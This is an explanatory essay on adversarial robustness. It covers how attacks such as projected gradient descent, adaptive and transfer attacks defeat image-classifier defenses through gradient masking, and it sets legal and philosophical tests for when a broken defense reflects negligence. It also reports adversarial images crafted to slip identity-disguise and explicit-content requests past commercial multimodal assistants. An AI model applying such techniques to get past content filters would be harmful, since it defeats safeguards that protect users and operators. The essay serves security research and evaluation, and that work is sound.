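# When a Broken Adversarial Defense Is Negligent Validation and When It Is Honest Error

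## What a robustness claim says and how it is shown to be false

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard illustration, someone adds noise too faint for a person to notice to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier that had recognised the panda now labels it a gibbon. Two research groups described the effect independently around 2013, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), and later work found it in speech recognition and object detection. A defense is a change to a model, its training or its inputs that is meant to resist such attacks. Its developer is whoever proposes or ships it and vouches for its robustness, including researchers who do so in academic papers.

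Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing a defense soon turn out to be incorrect. Such a paper contains an overclaim, a claim of more robustness than the defense has. A developer may overclaim because the testing was careless, or because nobody had reason to expect the attack that later broke the defense. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the developer claimed and what would refute it.

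### What a claim has to specify

To have a definite meaning, a robustness claim must specify a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and powers. The attacker may want to cause any wrong label or one particular wrong label. For a malware detector, the only error that matters may be labeling a malicious program as harmless.

The main limit on the attacker is the perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), the largest change to the input that the threat model allows. Its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the change. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value in an image by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The L2 norm is the overall length of the change (the square root of the summed squares), so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread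 it over all of them.

A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and the defense. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an example of a complete claim: 90 percent accuracy under L-infinity changes of at most 0.031 (roughly 8/255), against an attacker with full white-box access. The percentage is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Without a threat model, the claim is either impossible to test or trivially false, since an attacker who can change the input without limit can replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon.

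Giving the attacker white-box access follows a rule of cryptography that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that the security of a system must not depend on keeping its design secret. A defense may still hold a small secret, as a cipher holds a key, if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input are acceptable, so long as the attacker knows their distribution. Carlini and colleagues give the counterexample of a single fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output, which an attacker can recover by subtracting the output the model should have given from the output it gave. Artificial limits on computing power don't make a defense robust either. Athalye and colleagues point out that robustness has not increased if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead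 of one.

### Why an attack yields only an upper bound

With the threat model fixed, one can write robustness down as a formula. Carlini and colleagues give the worst-case loss as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x'),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an input, *y* its true label and *f* the model. The loss *L* grows as the model's answer gets worse, and *D* is the chosen measure of change. The maximum selects the most damaging version *x′* that the budget permits, and the expectation 𝔼 averages over inputs. If *L* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of inputs on which a perfect attacker could make the model answer wrongly, and the remaining share is the true robust accuracy.

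The maximum over inputs is usually hard to compute, unlike the average. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values. At a budget of 8/255, each can take up to 17 whole-number settings, which makes around 10 to the power 3,780 candidate images. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of neural networks is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that stays practical as networks grow. Random sampling is a poor substitute because it can miss rare failures that an attacker would deliberately search for. If a system fails one time in a billion, an example from Carlini and colleagues, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of catching a failure.

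So developers estimate robust accuracy by running an attack, which is a search for a damaging *x′*, and counting the inputs on which the search fails. Any input on which it succeeds is certainly vulnerable, but a better search might have succeeded on some of the others too. The accuracy measured under an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and further attacks can lower this bound but not raise it. Suppose two attacks each leave 60 percent of images correctly classified. If they succeed on the same images, the bound stays at 60 percent, but if they succeed on no images in common, it falls to 20 percent.

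This makes proof lopsided. One attack that drives accuracy well below the stated figure refutes the claim, and anybody can check the refutation by running the model on the altered images. No list of failed attacks establishes the claim, because the list leaves out the attack that nobody has tried yet. (One attack here means one method, applied across the test set. A single fooled image refutes only a claim of perfect robustness, as a claim of 90 percent already concedes one image in ten.)

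### What counts as a break

A break demonstrates, within the developer's own threat model, that robustness is well below the claim. Fooling the model is not enough. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) reported 46 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues attacked this defense with their own methods and reduced accuracy to 47 percent, so the claim stood even though the model misclassified more than half of the images.

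An attack outside the threat model does not refute the claim either. Carlini and colleagues write that if a developer promises robustness to L2 changes of length up to 1.5, adversarial examples with an L-infinity change below 0.1 are worth publishing because they suggest that the defense has limited practical use, but they do not break it. This rule protects developers from being judged on promises they never made, but it also lets them make almost any claim true by choosing a narrow enough threat model. For instance, a developer can assume that the attacker doesn't know the defense exists. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying that case and call success against such an attacker an absolute bare minimum.

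Even a reasonable budget is a simplification, because real attackers do not have to keep their changes small. An attacker can rewrite as much of a malicious program as they like, provided that it still works. Small budgets are justified because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against less constrained attackers too, although passing the test is little evidence that it will withstand them.

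### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. In white-box conditions, the attacker can compute the gradient with the same software that trains the network.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
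3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge. This is the projection.
5. Repeat until the loss stops rising, then start again from another random point and keep the best result.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and sgn for the sign of each component:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\big)\Big)$$

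A cheaper relative, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of full size and stops. It is a much weaker search.

PGD was not guaranteed to work well, because the loss can have many separate peaks and the attack climbs whichever one is near. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended on peaks that were far apart but almost equal in height, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do significantly better than PGD. The conjecture is reasonable for the networks they studied, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist. The argument also assumes that the gradient gives the attack a useful direction for increasing the loss.

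### Gradient masking: a worked example

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients no longer lead an attack to adversarial examples, even though those examples still exist. It takes little to cause, as a toy classifier shows.

The classifier takes 100 pixels with values between 0 and 1. It multiplies each by a weight of size 0.1, positive for some pixels and negative for others, and adds up the results along with a constant. A score above zero means "panda", and a score below zero means "gibbon". One image scores 0.2, so its margin is 0.2, and the budget is ε = 0.03 per pixel. The attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.03 and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003, but all 100 together lower it by 0.3, from 0.2 to −0.1, and the label flips. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave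 the general rule in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*: with *n* inputs and an average weight size of *m*, the score can move by ε*mn*. PGD finds this attack immediately, because the gradient of the score at each pixel is that pixel's weight.

Now the developer adds a defense that rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before classification. Suppose the rounded image still scores 0.2. Rounding is constant except where it jumps from one multiple to the next. Moving a pixel from 0.520 to 0.521 leaves its rounded value at 0.5, so the score does not change. The gradient is zero at all 100 pixels, and PGD cannot move from its starting point. Random starting points barely help. A typical one moves about 15 pixels across a rounding boundary, but about half of them in the wrong direction, and the gradient at the new point is again zero. Because PGD failed, the developer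 reports that the classifier is robust.

The defense adds no robustness. The rounding boundaries lie 0.1 apart, so a pixel with an arbitrary value has a 30 percent chance of being within 0.03 of the boundary that the attacker wants it to cross. The attacker can therefore still push about 30 of the 100 pixels across a boundary. Each crossing changes the rounded value by 0.1 and the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The expected shift is 30 × 0.01 = 0.3, the same as without the defense. The number of available pixels varies with the image, but the attacker needs only 21 to overcome a margin of 0.2, and about 98 images in 100 have that many.

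Bit-depth reduction, a published defense that cuts the number of colour levels in an image, applies the toy example's rounding step to real photographs. Athalye and colleagues bypassed it. They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused by a defense's design, whether through missing or incorrect gradients, randomness, or very deep computation. In other models, masking develops during training without anyone having designed it.

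Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, stressed that a defender can mask gradients unknowingly, and considered this a basic flaw in testing defenses by attacking them. He also used a staircase function to show that the problem extends beyond attacks. The CLEVER score uses gradients sampled around an image to estimate how large a perturbation it takes to fool the model, and it overestimates this size on a masked model.

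### Adaptive attacks and transfer attacks

Someone who knows about the rounding step can easily get past it. They leave it out when they compute the gradient, which gives them the weights again, and push every pixel 0.03 in the direction the weights indicate. Pixels near a boundary cross it, and the others don't weaken the attack. This is an adaptive attack, one designed against a particular defense by someone who knows how it works. Athalye and colleagues add that the attacker should design it after the developer has fully specified the defense, and that only the threat model should restrict the attack. If the developer then repairs the defense, a new adaptive attack has to account for the repair.

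A transfer attack reaches the same result by building adversarial examples on one model and using them on another. In the toy case, the attacker would train a similar classifier without rounding, attack it, and submit the altered images to the defended model. Adversarial examples often carry over between networks, even those with different architectures and training data, and the substitute has no masked gradients to hinder the attack. *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, a 2026 survey, reports that transfer attacks are often more successful against heavily rounded models than against full-precision ones.

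### Image defenses in 2026

Robustness to adversarial images remains an open problem in deployed systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used plain PGD, an existing algorithm, to craft adversarial images on publicly available image models. They then transferred these images to commercial systems that answer questions about pictures, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to disguise a person's identity or get explicit content past a filter, success rates ranged from 22 to 100 percent across six systems.

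Two families of defense have held up in research, though with drawbacks. In adversarial training, which targets the worst-case loss, PGD finds a damaging version of each training image, and the training step adjusts the weights to classify that version correctly. This gives no guarantee, because PGD only approximates the maximum loss. Its measured results have still risen far above the original 46 percent, according to figures that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The newest model on that leaderboard dates from 2024.

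Certified methods compute a lower bound instead. In the toy classifier without rounding, the 100 weights of size 0.1 mean that a change of ε per pixel can move the score by at most 10ε. With a margin of 0.2, no attack can flip the label by changing each pixel by less than 0.02. For deep networks, the factor of 10 becomes the Lipschitz constant, the most by which the network can amplify a change in its input. An ordinary network's constant is unknown, and crude estimates are far too large to be useful, so researchers build networks that keep it small by design. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such a design to two billion parameters. The main alternative, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. It works with any underlying model, but it is slow and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

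| Defense | Test set and budget | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | upper bound | Bunzel |
| Adversarial training | ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.12% | upper bound | Bunzel |
| Lipschitz network | CIFAR-10, L2 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | lower bound | Hu and colleagues |
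| Lipschitz network | ImageNet, L2 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | lower bound | Hu and colleagues |
| Lipschitz network | ImageNet, L2 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | lower bound | Hu and colleagues |

ImageNet is a much harder dataset of photographs in a thousand classes. The certified CIFAR-10 figure looks better than the one for adversarial training only because its budget is far smaller. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation whose L2 norm is about twelve times the certified 36/255.

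Defenses in both families have lower ordinary accuracy than undefended models, the best of which reach 99.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 91 percent on ImageNet. More computing power will not close the remaining gap soon. Brau and colleagues cite a model that reached 74 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on 300 million generated images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The scaling law fitted to that line of work has a ceiling near 90 percent, and reaching it would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

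A certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, and the prediction may still be wrong. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, that anyone has certified at radii comparable to those for older image networks. Certificates can also be false, because the theorem behind them assumes exact numbers, while the program that issues them uses rounded ones and may contain errors. Tobler and colleagues found flaws in the published code of one certifier that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, it certified a model as robust on 98.42 percent of a test set of handwritten digits, although adversarial examples existed inside the certified radius. A false certificate is also an overclaim, and an attack inside the stated radius shows that it is false.

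## What separates negligence from honest error

An attack that breaks a defense shows that the developer's claim was false, but whether the developer was at fault depends on how they came to make it. Negligence is conduct that falls below the care a reasonable person would take in the same circumstances, and for skilled work the comparison is with a competent member of the profession. The standard of care for a developer who vouches for a defense is therefore the testing that a competent researcher in the field would have done at the time. Testing that falls below this standard is negligent validation, even if the developer sincerely believed the result.

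### Negligence and its neighbours

The developer announced that the toy classifier was robust because PGD had failed against its rounding step. If researchers had already published that rounding sets gradients to zero, and the developer had not checked the literature, the testing was negligent. If nobody had yet described the problem, and the developer had tried everything a competent researcher would have tried, the announcement was an honest error. If the developer suspected that zero gradients had disabled PGD and published without checking, that was reckless, because recklessness means going ahead despite a known risk. Fraud requires deceit, and the developer would have committed it by telling customers that the model was robust after attacking it without the rounding step and seeing the attack succeed.

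Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes even if it took all due care, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. US law imposes strict liability on a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and courts are reluctant to add to the list.

A legal claim of negligence also requires more than carelessness. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, the legal scholar Cecil Abungu (2026) lists five elements in US law: a duty of care, a breach, factual causation, proximate causation (a close enough link between the breach and the injury) and the injury itself. A paper that overstates a defense but injures nobody gives nobody grounds to sue for negligence. The comparison with a reasonable developer concerns breach, and it applies whether or not anyone was harmed.

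US rules on research misconduct set a higher threshold than negligence, requiring at least recklessness. They cover only research supported by the Public Health Service, so many papers on adversarial examples fall outside them, but they show how a regulator separates wrongdoing from mistakes. Misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The current rule, as quoted in Report on Research Compliance (2024), excludes "honest error or differences of opinion". Under *Requirements for findings of research misconduct* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, a finding requires a significant departure from the accepted practices of the relevant research community. The researcher must also have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and the evidence must show that the allegation is more likely true than not.

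The federal Office of Research Integrity's *State of Mind Guidance* (2026) defines recklessness as acting "with indifference to a known risk" of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. A researcher who carelessly fails to notice the risk is therefore not guilty of misconduct. The office had proposed to define honest error as "a mistake made in good faith", but dropped the definition from the final rule, according to Mondaq's *Research Misconduct ORI Issues Final Rule With Modernized And Streamlined Regulations*. That definition would have covered both careless and careful mistakes, since a researcher can make either in good faith. For broken defenses, the useful sense of "honest error" also requires reasonable care.

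Falsification covers some overclaims. The earlier wording of the rule, reproduced in the Online Ethics Center's *Federal Policy on Research Misconduct*, includes omitting results so that the research record is inaccurate. A developer who deletes a successful attack from the results could meet this definition, but one who never ran the attack has no result to omit, so negligence is the only possible charge.

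### Careless testing behind a true claim

The mathematician William Kingdon Clifford gave the classic account of sincere but careless belief in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows that the ship is old, was not well built and has often needed repairs, and he wonders whether he should pay for a thorough overhaul. He talks himself out of his doubts by reasoning that the ship has survived many storms and that Providence will surely protect the families on board. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes that it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money. Clifford held him guilty of the deaths because the evidence he had gave him no right to his belief.

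Clifford then supposed that the ship had arrived safely, and held the owner just as guilty. In his second example, people publicly accuse their neighbours of serious wrongdoing on poor evidence. Clifford wrote that even if better evidence later proved the accusation true, the accusers "would not be innocent, they would only be not found out."

The same can happen with a defense. Suppose a developer tests a model only with the fast gradient sign method, a weak attack, measures 55 percent robust accuracy and claims that the true figure is above 40 percent. Stronger attacks later lower the measured figure, but only to 45 percent. The claim has survived, but the developer's weak test did not provide adequate grounds for making it.

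Negligence law treats luck similarly when it judges conduct. Abungu retells an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They owe very different damages, but they were equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same dangers. So one cannot count careless developers by counting broken defenses, since some of those defenses were tested carefully and some careless testing goes unnoticed because the defense happens to hold.

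Clifford considered the objection that the shipowner's wrong lay in his action and not his belief, since he could have been certain the ship was sound and still had her examined before trusting lives to her. Clifford agreed that a person with a fixed belief can still choose what to do, but he thought the belief was wrong too, because someone already convinced cannot investigate fairly. His concession is enough for judging developers, because a developer who cannot help believing in a defense can still run another test.

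### How much care is reasonable

Reasonable care does not require every possible precaution. The best-known formula for where it stops comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a US Second Circuit Court of Appeals decision about the *Anna C*, a barge that sank in New York harbour in January 1944. After two men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines badly, the barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, who was supposed to look after the barge, had been away for 21 hours without a valid excuse.

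Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty to guard against such accidents depends on three variables: the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

$$B < PL$$

For a defense, *B* is the burden of running another test, *P* is the chance that the defense has a flaw of the kind the test detects, and *L* is the harm that would follow if people relied on the false claim. One has to estimate all three as they stood before the defense was broken. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He noted that the danger rises when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded, and that a bargee cannot be confined to the barge. The court held only that, in a harbour so busy with wartime traffic, the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours unless the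 bargee had an excuse for being away.

The court also held the owner responsible only for damage that the bargee's absence had caused. The two men would have ignored any protest from the bargee about the lines, so his absence did not cause the breakaway, and the owner could recover the full cost of the collision. But the bargee would have found the leak and called the tugs, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Similarly, a skipped test explains an overclaim only if the test would have revealed the flaw.

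Some scholars reject this kind of calculation when people may be hurt. Gregory Keating, whom Abungu cites, argues that tort law should require people to prevent physical harm as far as reasonably possible, instead of weighing the harm against the burden of doing so. This disagreement matters for a defense that protects a vehicle or a medical device, but much less for a paper that omits a test that would have taken an afternoon, because that omission is hard to justify on either view.

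A developer may reply that nobody else ran the test either. Hand dealt with that excuse in an earlier case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow off the New Jersey coast. The weather bureau broadcast two forecasts a day. Four other tows had sheltered at the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of the morning forecast, and the evening forecast was worse. The two tugs missed both forecasts because the only radios aboard, the masters' private sets, were not working.

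Only one coastal line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could argue that going without was normal. Hand answered that common practice is usually prudent but never defines prudence, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it gave tugs warnings they could get in no other way. The decision did not need that broad principle, because some tugs had radios and some did not, so there was no settled custom. The court could simply say that the more cautious owners were right.

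American courts have since applied the principle to testing. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a pressure test for glaucoma, although standard practice did not require the test routinely at that age. Common practice still counts as evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strongly indicating negligence. A company that follows them has a good argument, but not a complete one. The research misconduct rule is more forgiving because it measures conduct against accepted practice, so a researcher who tests badly has not departed from that practice if most of the field tests badly too.

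### No judging by later knowledge

An attack often looks obvious once somebody has published it. *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), a decision of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, is the classic warning against judging with hindsight. On 13 October 1947 two men had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield, and the spinal anaesthetic left both paralysed from the waist down. To prevent infection, the hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant that destroys nerves. Phenol had seeped into two of the ampoules through cracks too fine to see.

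The anaesthetist, Dr Graham, knew that phenol in the spine would be a disaster, and he examined every ampoule for cracks before using it. Neither he nor competent anaesthetists in general knew that an ampoule could have a crack that careful inspection would miss. A textbook first drew the British profession's attention to the danger in 1951. The court found no negligence. Lord Justice Denning wrote, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." He added that a hospital that continued the practice after the 1951 warning could not complain if a court found it negligent.

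People are excused for not knowing something at the time only if nobody could have expected them to know it. In *Roe*, Lord Justice Morris judged Graham by what he knew or reasonably ought to have known, taking into account the medical literature of the time. *Roe* therefore does not excuse a developer who has not read the leading papers on attacks.

The decision is harder to reconcile with *The T.J. Hooper* than it first appears. In 1947 some hospitals dyed the phenol a deep colour, which would have made any leak into an ampoule visible. Graham could have taken the same precaution with a one-sentence instruction to a nurse. Yet Lord Justice Somervell thought it wrong to infer negligence merely because other hospitals used dye, whereas Hand had counted the example of more cautious owners against the tugs' owner.

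The two cases differ in what people knew about the danger. Every tug master knew about storms, and the value of a forecast was plain. Graham had never heard of using dye as a precaution and had no reason to think inspection was insufficient. In Hand's terms, *B* was close to zero in *Roe*, but *P* also seemed to be zero to a competent anaesthetist in 1947. For developers, then, whether a weakness was known matters more than whether a test existed that would have found it. Once researchers have published a way that defenses fail, a developer who does not check for it is in the position of the tug owner.

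*Roe* also bears on whether a break is by itself evidence of negligence. Lawyers use the maxim *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", for events that would probably not have happened without negligence. Denning thought that paralysis after minor surgery called for an explanation from the hospital. Once the hospital had given one, the maxim no longer applied, and the only issue was whether anyone had been negligent on the known facts. A developer can reasonably be expected to explain a break too, but the break should not by itself establish negligence, because even good testing gives only an upper bound on robustness.

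### Whether unwitting carelessness deserves blame

Many careless developers never doubt their defenses, unlike Clifford's shipowner, who suppressed his doubts about his ship. Philosophers disagree about whether people who never had doubts deserve blame for their carelessness.

Holly Smith set out the problem in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). In her example, a doctor who has not kept up with the medical journals gives a premature baby a high concentration of oxygen, which causes severe eye damage. A recent article had reported this danger. Smith separates the doctor's failure to read the journals, which she calls the "benighting act", from the treatment that follows. The doctor seems to be to blame for not reading the journals, but it is less clear that the doctor is also to blame for the treatment, because at that moment the doctor is trying to help the baby and sees no reason not to give the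 oxygen. A developer who ignores the literature on attacks and later publishes a false claim in good faith is in the same position.

Gideon Rosen argued in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) and *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004) that we are hardly ever entitled to be confident that somebody is to blame. In his view, people who act wrongly out of ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance, which must result from an earlier blameworthy failure, such as not reading or not asking. But they may also have been unaware that this earlier failure was wrong, in which case they are to blame for it only if that ignorance results from a still earlier blameworthy failure. The regress stops only at an act that the person knew at the time to be wrong all things considered, and such acts are difficult to identify, even in oneself.

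Suppose a developer did not test for gradient masking because they had not heard of it. They had not read the relevant papers because they sincerely thought they already knew enough. Rosen's argument gives no ground for blaming them unless someone can find a point at which they knew they were cutting a corner.

William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that the regress can end earlier. He argued that people are also to blame for ignorance they could reasonably have been expected to avoid, if it came from vices they exercised voluntarily, such as overconfidence, laziness or dismissing other views. George Sher went further in *Who Knew?* (2009) and did not require a knowing choice at all. On his account, people can be responsible for a lapse if they should have noticed the problem and failed to because of the attitudes and traits that make them who they are.

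These replies fit how people ordinarily judge one another, but they do not refute Rosen, who can still ask why it is fair to blame people for traits they did not knowingly choose. His argument is weaker when applied to developers of defenses than to most people, because their field studies opponents who look for overlooked weaknesses, and they can rarely say that it never occurred to them to look for one. Many consciously decide to stop testing and publish, but published papers seldom show whether a particular developer knew at that moment that they should continue.

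The dispute also doesn't change the standard of care. Calling validation negligent is a judgment about the testing, based on comparing what the developer did with what a competent researcher would have done. If Rosen is right, a negligent developer may not deserve personal blame, but the testing was still inadequate and readers still had good reason to distrust the result.

### Foreseeable under which description

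Developers whose defenses have failed can say that nobody could have foreseen the attack. Whether this is true depends on how specifically one describes the attack. Developers of almost any defense could foresee that someone who knows how it works would find a way around it, but they could rarely foresee the exact loss function, step size and starting point that succeeded.

The outcome in *Roe* depended on how narrowly the danger was described. Graham foresaw that phenol might enter an ampoule through a crack and inspected the ampoules for that reason, but he did not foresee a crack that inspection would miss. The judges relied on the narrower description and cleared him. This was reasonable because his precaution was adequate for the danger he knew about, and only the unknown danger required more.

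US courts have no single rule on foreseeability. According to Abungu, most do not require a defendant to have foreseen the exact injury when they decide whether the defendant took reasonable care. On proximate cause, they ask whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk, and a claim may fail if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. On duty, courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have dropped foreseeability, while New York courts examine the particular facts closely. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept" and observe that courts sometimes label an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair.

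Abungu argues for a broad description in cases where an autonomous AI agent causes personal injury and the victim sues the developer. In the example, a hospital's agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. The developer could argue that this particular error arose from an unpredictable interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. In a state that examines the facts closely at the duty stage, that argument could end the case before a jury hears it.

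Abungu replies that developers create this unpredictability themselves. They choose large neural networks over simpler, more transparent models because the networks are more accurate, and they choose training methods that let an agent find its own way to a goal. Abungu calls these "abstraction choices" because the developer defines the task by its inputs and outputs and leaves the workings in between unspecified. Abungu considers it unjust for developers to escape liability by pointing to opacity they accepted in return for performance, and therefore argues that courts should treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable when they decide whether the developer owed a duty of care.

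One objection is that a category this broad makes everything foreseeable. The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating have argued that duties that ignore foreseeability are unreasonably burdensome and bring no extra precautions, because nobody can guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu answers that the proposal changes only the duty stage, so a developer could still argue later that they took reasonable care, or that the particular harm was not a foreseeable result of what they did. Abungu also suggests that the broader duty might encourage general precautions, such as more transparent models.

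This answer protects the proposal from the objection, but it also limits what the proposal can establish about a broken defense. The broad description shows that a developer has to take hostile attacks seriously. Whether the testing was adequate is a question of breach. Abungu wants no change to that part of the law, and courts there look at what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. If the broad description decided breach too, every break would count as negligence and none as honest error, because every developer knows that some attack may succeed.

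The claim that opacity is a choice is more convincing for an added defense than for neural networks in general, where it is disputable because a simpler model often cannot do the same job. A developer who puts a rounding step in front of a classifier could have left it out, and that step stops PGD from working. A developer who has made the model harder to test in this way has a weak excuse in saying that the standard test found nothing.

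The most useful description of a failure for judging breach is specific enough to identify a precaution but does not depend on knowing the exact attack. "An attack succeeds" is too general for a developer to know what to test. Gradient masking, however, is a known type of failure, and a developer can check a defense for it without predicting the attack that will eventually exploit it.

### Four questions for a broken defense

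Four questions bring these principles to bear on a particular case.

1. **What did the developer claim?** The threat model and the stated figure determine what the tests had to support. "This model resisted PGD with these settings" needs much less evidence than "this model is robust".

2. **Which tests were public knowledge at that date?** *Roe* rules out anything that researchers learned later. *The T.J. Hooper* rules out the excuse that few others ran the test, provided that the weakness it detects was already known.

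3. **Would those tests have exposed the flaw at a reasonable cost?** A developer who skipped a known test was careless if the burden was small compared with the risk. But if the test would have missed the flaw anyway, skipping it did not cause the overclaim, just as the bargee's absence did not cause the barges to break loose.

4. **Did the developer's own results contain warning signs?** A result that makes little sense for a truly robust model raises the probability of a flaw, and so the amount of testing that is reasonable. It can make a developer negligent even where the literature offers no ready-made test. A developer who understood the sign and published regardless was reckless.

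Suppose that in 2019, a year after Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published their bypass of bit-depth reduction, the developer of the rounding classifier had claimed robustness to every change of up to 0.03 per pixel. This would be negligence on every count, because the claim covered all attacks within the budget, the weakness was public, a few lines of code to attack the model without the rounding step would have revealed the flaw, and the developer's own run of PGD had produced only zero gradients. If the developer had made the same claim before anyone had described gradient masking, the zero gradients would be the only evidence of negligence, and the judgment would depend on whether a competent researcher of the time would have investigated why the attack had not changed the input.

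## Which attacks on the 2018 defenses could have been foreseen

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted thirteen papers on defenses for its 2018 meeting, by the count that Athalye and colleagues gave in a talk. They attacked the nine whose developers claimed robustness to a white-box attacker without offering a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The claims for the other two held. All nine groups had the same deadline and the same literature to draw on, so the better tests among them are evidence of what the others could have done.

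| Defense | What it does | Test set and budget | Accuracy the developers reported | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Rebuilds the image before classifying it | ImageNet, normalized L2 0.01 | over 60% | 0% |
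| Random resizing and padding | Varies the image's size and position | ImageNet, L-infinity 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 76.7% (at half this budget) | 0.1% (corrected in 2020) |
| PixelDefend | Nudges the image towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Swaps the image for the closest one a generator can draw | MNIST (handwritten digits), L2 0.005 | over 95% (best model) | 55% |
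| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images by their distances to other images | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.015 | no tailored attack succeeded | 2% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds examples built on an earlier model | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

### How the defenses obfuscated gradients

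Athalye and colleagues traced the failures to shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, like the zero gradients of the rounding classifier. Numerical instability can also shatter the gradients of a defense that is mathematically smooth.

Gradients are stochastic when the defense draws fresh random numbers for each input. An attacker who computes the gradient from one draw learns how to fool the model under that draw, but the model will use a different draw next time.

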